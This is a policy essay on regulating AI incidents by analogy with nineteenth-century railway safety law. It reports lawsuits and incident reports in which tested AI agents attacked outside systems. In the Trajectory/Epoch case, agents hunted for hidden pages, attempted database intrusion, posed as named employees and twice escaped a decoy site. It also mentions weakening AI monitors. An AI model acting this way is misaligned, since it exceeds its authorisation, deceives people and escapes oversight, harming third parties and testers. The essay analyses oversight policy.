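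California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations yet, but if they are true, even subpoenas did not get the state a full list of incidents.

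The most detailed outside account of the Hugging Face attack came from people with no legal powers. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in places. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. Such early access is valuable, and the investigators thanked OpenAI for it, but companies are free not to offer it. Railway inspectors were in much the same position before 1871, although they had the backing of a government department.

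Other private investigators work entirely from outside. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects examples of agents behaving strangely on the public internet. For one entry from October 2026, Transluce could not identify the model or who was running it.

In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed that the United States create a National Algorithms Safety Board. He modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. The transportation board can compel evidence and publishes its findings, and its reports can't be used in lawsuits for damages. It can't order changes, but the Department of Transportation must reply to its recommendations within 90 days. This duty to reply improves on the Board of Trade's system, under which the railway company never had to explain why it was leaving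 its signalling unchanged after Clayton Tunnel. An AI board would have to choose its cases carefully, since it would face far more incidents than a crash investigator does, and most of the evidence would be in the developers' own logs.

### The tests that reached Epoch AI's website

Epoch AI is a research group that, among other things, tests what AI models can do. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an incident from October 2026, when a firm called Trajectory Labs was testing how AI agents behave under pressure. Trajectory gave the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live website for answers that did not exist. They looked for hidden parts of the site, tried to break into its database, and posed as Epoch employees by name and job title. Trajectory then redirected them to a copy of the site. The agents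 twice recognised the copy and found their way back to the real site.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events and states that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch AI and Trajectory published their accounts on the same day in November. Trajectory openly described its failures, including a gap in supervision when a manager went on medical leave.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required any of this. Both laws place duties on companies that train frontier models, and Trajectory was testing other companies' models. Nobody was injured either, so the 1842 railway rule on serious injuries would not have covered the case. But a regulator with the Board's later power to name dangerous kinds of accident could have listed any case in which an agent acts against a computer system without its owner's consent. Trajectory would then have had to report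 the first event at once, instead of publishing an account at least 13 days after the last one. Prompt notice might not have stopped the later events, since Trajectory already knew about the first and had tried to deal with it, but it would have let an official ask whether a copy of the website was enough when the agents could still reach the original.

Trajectory admitted to a lapse in supervision, even though a claimant's lawyer could have quoted the admission if the agents had done real damage. Under the railway arrangement, the firm could have told the regulator everything in a privileged return, and the public would have learned the causes from the inspector. That protection would have mattered more to a less candid firm, and a rule can't depend on every firm being as willing to disclose as Trajectory was.

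The published inquiry would have added most. An investigator could have compared both organisations' logs, questioned the staff, and asked why nobody took over from the absent manager. He would also have known about earlier cases. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar incident in July involving the British government's own testers. During a routine hacking test with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI noticed because its security team saw unusual data leaving its systems. Counting the Hugging Face attack, agents at three testing organisations acted against outsiders within four months. The Board's annual reports put similar railway cases side by side, which is how its officers came to condemn self-acting points. Nobody has that job for AI, so each organisation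 drew its own lessons.

Neely, who advises company boards, is more hopeful about the episode. He thinks each organisation behaved well because it knew the other would publish, and that this did more for testing standards than any bill. He expects law to follow, as American workplace safety law followed the private laboratory that insurers funded from 1894 to test electrical goods. He has a point, since publicity did persuade some railway directors, but Parliament had to require the returns on signals and brakes before anyone could publicise them. Epoch also studies AI for a living, so it could recognise an agent in its records and had readers who cared. A local library whose catalogue was attacked in the same way might never know what had happened.

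### How a finding becomes a rule

Suppose investigators agree that AI agents being tested should not be able to reach other people's computers without permission. The ways to make developers and testers act on this differ mainly in speed and in who can refuse.

A company can change its own policy in days, and can drop a new one as quickly as it adopted it. Parekh reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice between July and late September. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes another voluntary step, a reporting framework announced with the disclosure of six more incidents. SB 53 slightly limits a company's freedom to change its policies. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own published safety framework, and must publish any material change to it, with reasons, within 30 days. But it can still choose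 a weaker framework. A written policy also doesn't ensure that staff follow it. The company at Clayton Tunnel had a printed five-minute rule, but its signalman was working to three minutes, and the Californian complaint alleges that OpenAI did not comply with its own internal policies.

An industry code binds whoever signs it. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for organisations that test AI: informed consent beforehand, active monitoring during the test, and full reporting afterwards. If testers adopted these standards, and developers refused to hire any who hadn't, the standards would have some force without a law. The European code of practice has more force because the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance with the AI Act. It also sets firm deadlines that the Act lacks. Signatories must send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in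 a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted.

A technical standard turns a general duty into requirements a tester can check, such as which connections a test environment must block and how often someone must try to get past the block. In Europe, companies that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Writing these standards for AI has been slow. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce standards on ten subjects by April 2025, mainly for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices. The first draft reached public consultation in October 2025, when the two bodies also adopted exceptional measures to finish the main standards by late 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing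 the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, largely because the standards weren't ready.

Even on the standards bodies' own revised timetable, the work would take about three and a half years, because experts from many countries and companies have to agree on a text before national bodies comment and vote on it. A small group of independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models in about ten months. The Board of Trade issued its requirements for new railways even faster, since it could write the list itself and copy what the best companies already did. Much of AI has no such settled practice, so rushing would sometimes produce a standard that nobody knew how to meet.

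A regulator's order can bind firms that would never sign a voluntary code. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's new office will be able to make rules. It could become the nearest American equivalent of the Board after 1889, though its rules must stay within the subjects the RAISE Act covers. California's Office of Emergency Services has much less power to make rules. On incidents, SB 53 lets it make regulations accepting a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own, and little else.

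Only a legislature can create a new power, and legislatures usually wait for a scandal. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI is now asking for a stricter SB 53, after its own incident and similar ones at Anthropic and Meta fell outside the law. Railway companies, by contrast, were still resisting compulsory safety measures in the year of the Armagh disaster. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want a stricter law, because it has already paid for new precautions and would like its competitors to pay too. That motive is no reason to reject the request, since American railways got the full benefit of automatic couplers only when every company had to fit them.

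### Methods and results

A rule about testing could require a method, such as having a second AI model watch the agents at all times. Or it could require a result, such as that no agent reach an outside system without the consent of that system's owner, and let the tester decide how to achieve it.

Requiring a particular safety method by law is risky while methods are changing. The brake conditions of 1889 lasted because they specified only the result. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. A legislature that made this practice mandatory in 2026 would have required something AISI already reports is becoming less reliable.

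But a rule that requires a result is useful only if someone can check the result. A railway inspector could uncouple a train and see whether the brakes came on. A tester can likewise try to connect to the outside world from inside a test environment, although an AI agent may find a route the tester missed. A rule that a model must never deceive its developer can't be checked this way, because testers can count only the deceptions they detect. For problems like this, a regulator may have to settle for rules on method, such as requiring developers to keep complete logs and have outsiders read a sample of them. Such rules make it easier to find out what went wrong, although they don't make the model honest.

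### Revising rules and reaching older models

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year from January 2027, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. The department can only recommend changes, so an outdated number stays in force until the legislature acts. The European Commission can change its computing threshold itself, which suits a number that will need changing. A review of the whole EU AI Act is due by August 2029 and every four years after that, which is a long gap when developers release new models every few weeks.

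Some critics of regulation would prefer expiry dates, under which a rule lapses unless legislators renew it. This prevents rules from staying in force only because nobody repeals them, but it also encourages companies to delay compliance. The Great Northern of Ireland had 18 months to install brakes and signals under its order of 1890. If the Act had been due to lapse in 1892, the directors would have been tempted to put off the work in case it did. A compulsory review with power to amend keeps most of the benefit without encouraging delay.

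New rules also have to deal with models already in use, which should be easier than it was for existing railways. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or better monitoring without rebuilding the model, so a regulator could reasonably set a deadline of weeks for these changes. Retraining takes longer and may introduce new faults. Exempting older models also does less harm than exempting old junctions, because models go out of use quickly while a junction could stay unchanged for decades. Models with published weights are the exception, because a regulator has to impose any requirements on their developers before publication.

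### Whether to wait for accidents

Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, argued in September 2026 that legislators who act before engineers understand a problem will choose a remedy that soon looks foolish, and that companies will then have to keep paying for it while better ideas go unused.

Safety rules made too early can require the wrong thing. Parliament had to reverse its early rule on level-crossing gates, and if it had passed a brake law in 1873, that law might well have required the wrong type of brake. The Red Flag Act is a similar case from road law.

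Mistakes tended to last longer when they were written into an Act. The limits in the Red Flag Act stood for 31 years because only Parliament could lift them, but the Board could withdraw its approval of the unreliable alarm cord without a new Act. Sinofsky's objection is therefore much stronger against technical details in a statute than against a general duty whose details an expert body can revise.

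Waiting to regulate can also lock in the wrong fix. While the government waited in the 1870s, many companies bought brakes that were not automatic, like those on both trains at Armagh, and each purchase made them more reluctant to change. No rule had required these brakes, but by 1889 replacing them was far more expensive than buying automatic ones after the Newark trials would have been.

Those who want early rules reply that AI may not allow for this kind of learning, because the first serious accident could be a catastrophe. Railway history can't settle this point, because even the worst accidents each destroyed only a train or two, and Parliament could always legislate afterwards. One encouraging precedent for acting early is the sixfold safety margin for iron bridges, which the royal commission recommended before anyone fully understood the Dee collapse. It is hard to say, though, what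 an AI developer should apply such a margin to.

The disagreement can be put in rough figures. Suppose an early rule turns out to be useless for ordinary purposes, costs the industry $100 million a year, and takes five years to repeal. The mistake costs $500 million. If the rule also lowers the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe over those years by half a percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of the same amount:

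0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million

If money is all that counts, people should want the rule only if they think it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than one in 200. Nobody can measure that probability. Sinofsky's side can fairly point out that the wrong fix may not lower the chance at all, and could raise it if people trusted the fix and took fewer precautions. The other side can answer that a catastrophe, unlike a bad rule, can't be undone. That is a good reason to accept some rules that will turn out to be mistaken, provided that they are easy to repeal, but any particular rule still needs some evidence that it would work.

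LawAI argues that compulsory incident reports are suitable while experts and politicians still disagree, because real incidents can help settle the argument. Requiring reports also avoids most of Sinofsky's objection, since it doesn't commit anyone to a remedy. But if the reports cover only deaths, injuries and enormous losses, officials will still be waiting for accidents. Near misses are the only incidents they could learn from before a first catastrophe. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and under the current definition it need not mention the attack on Hugging Face.
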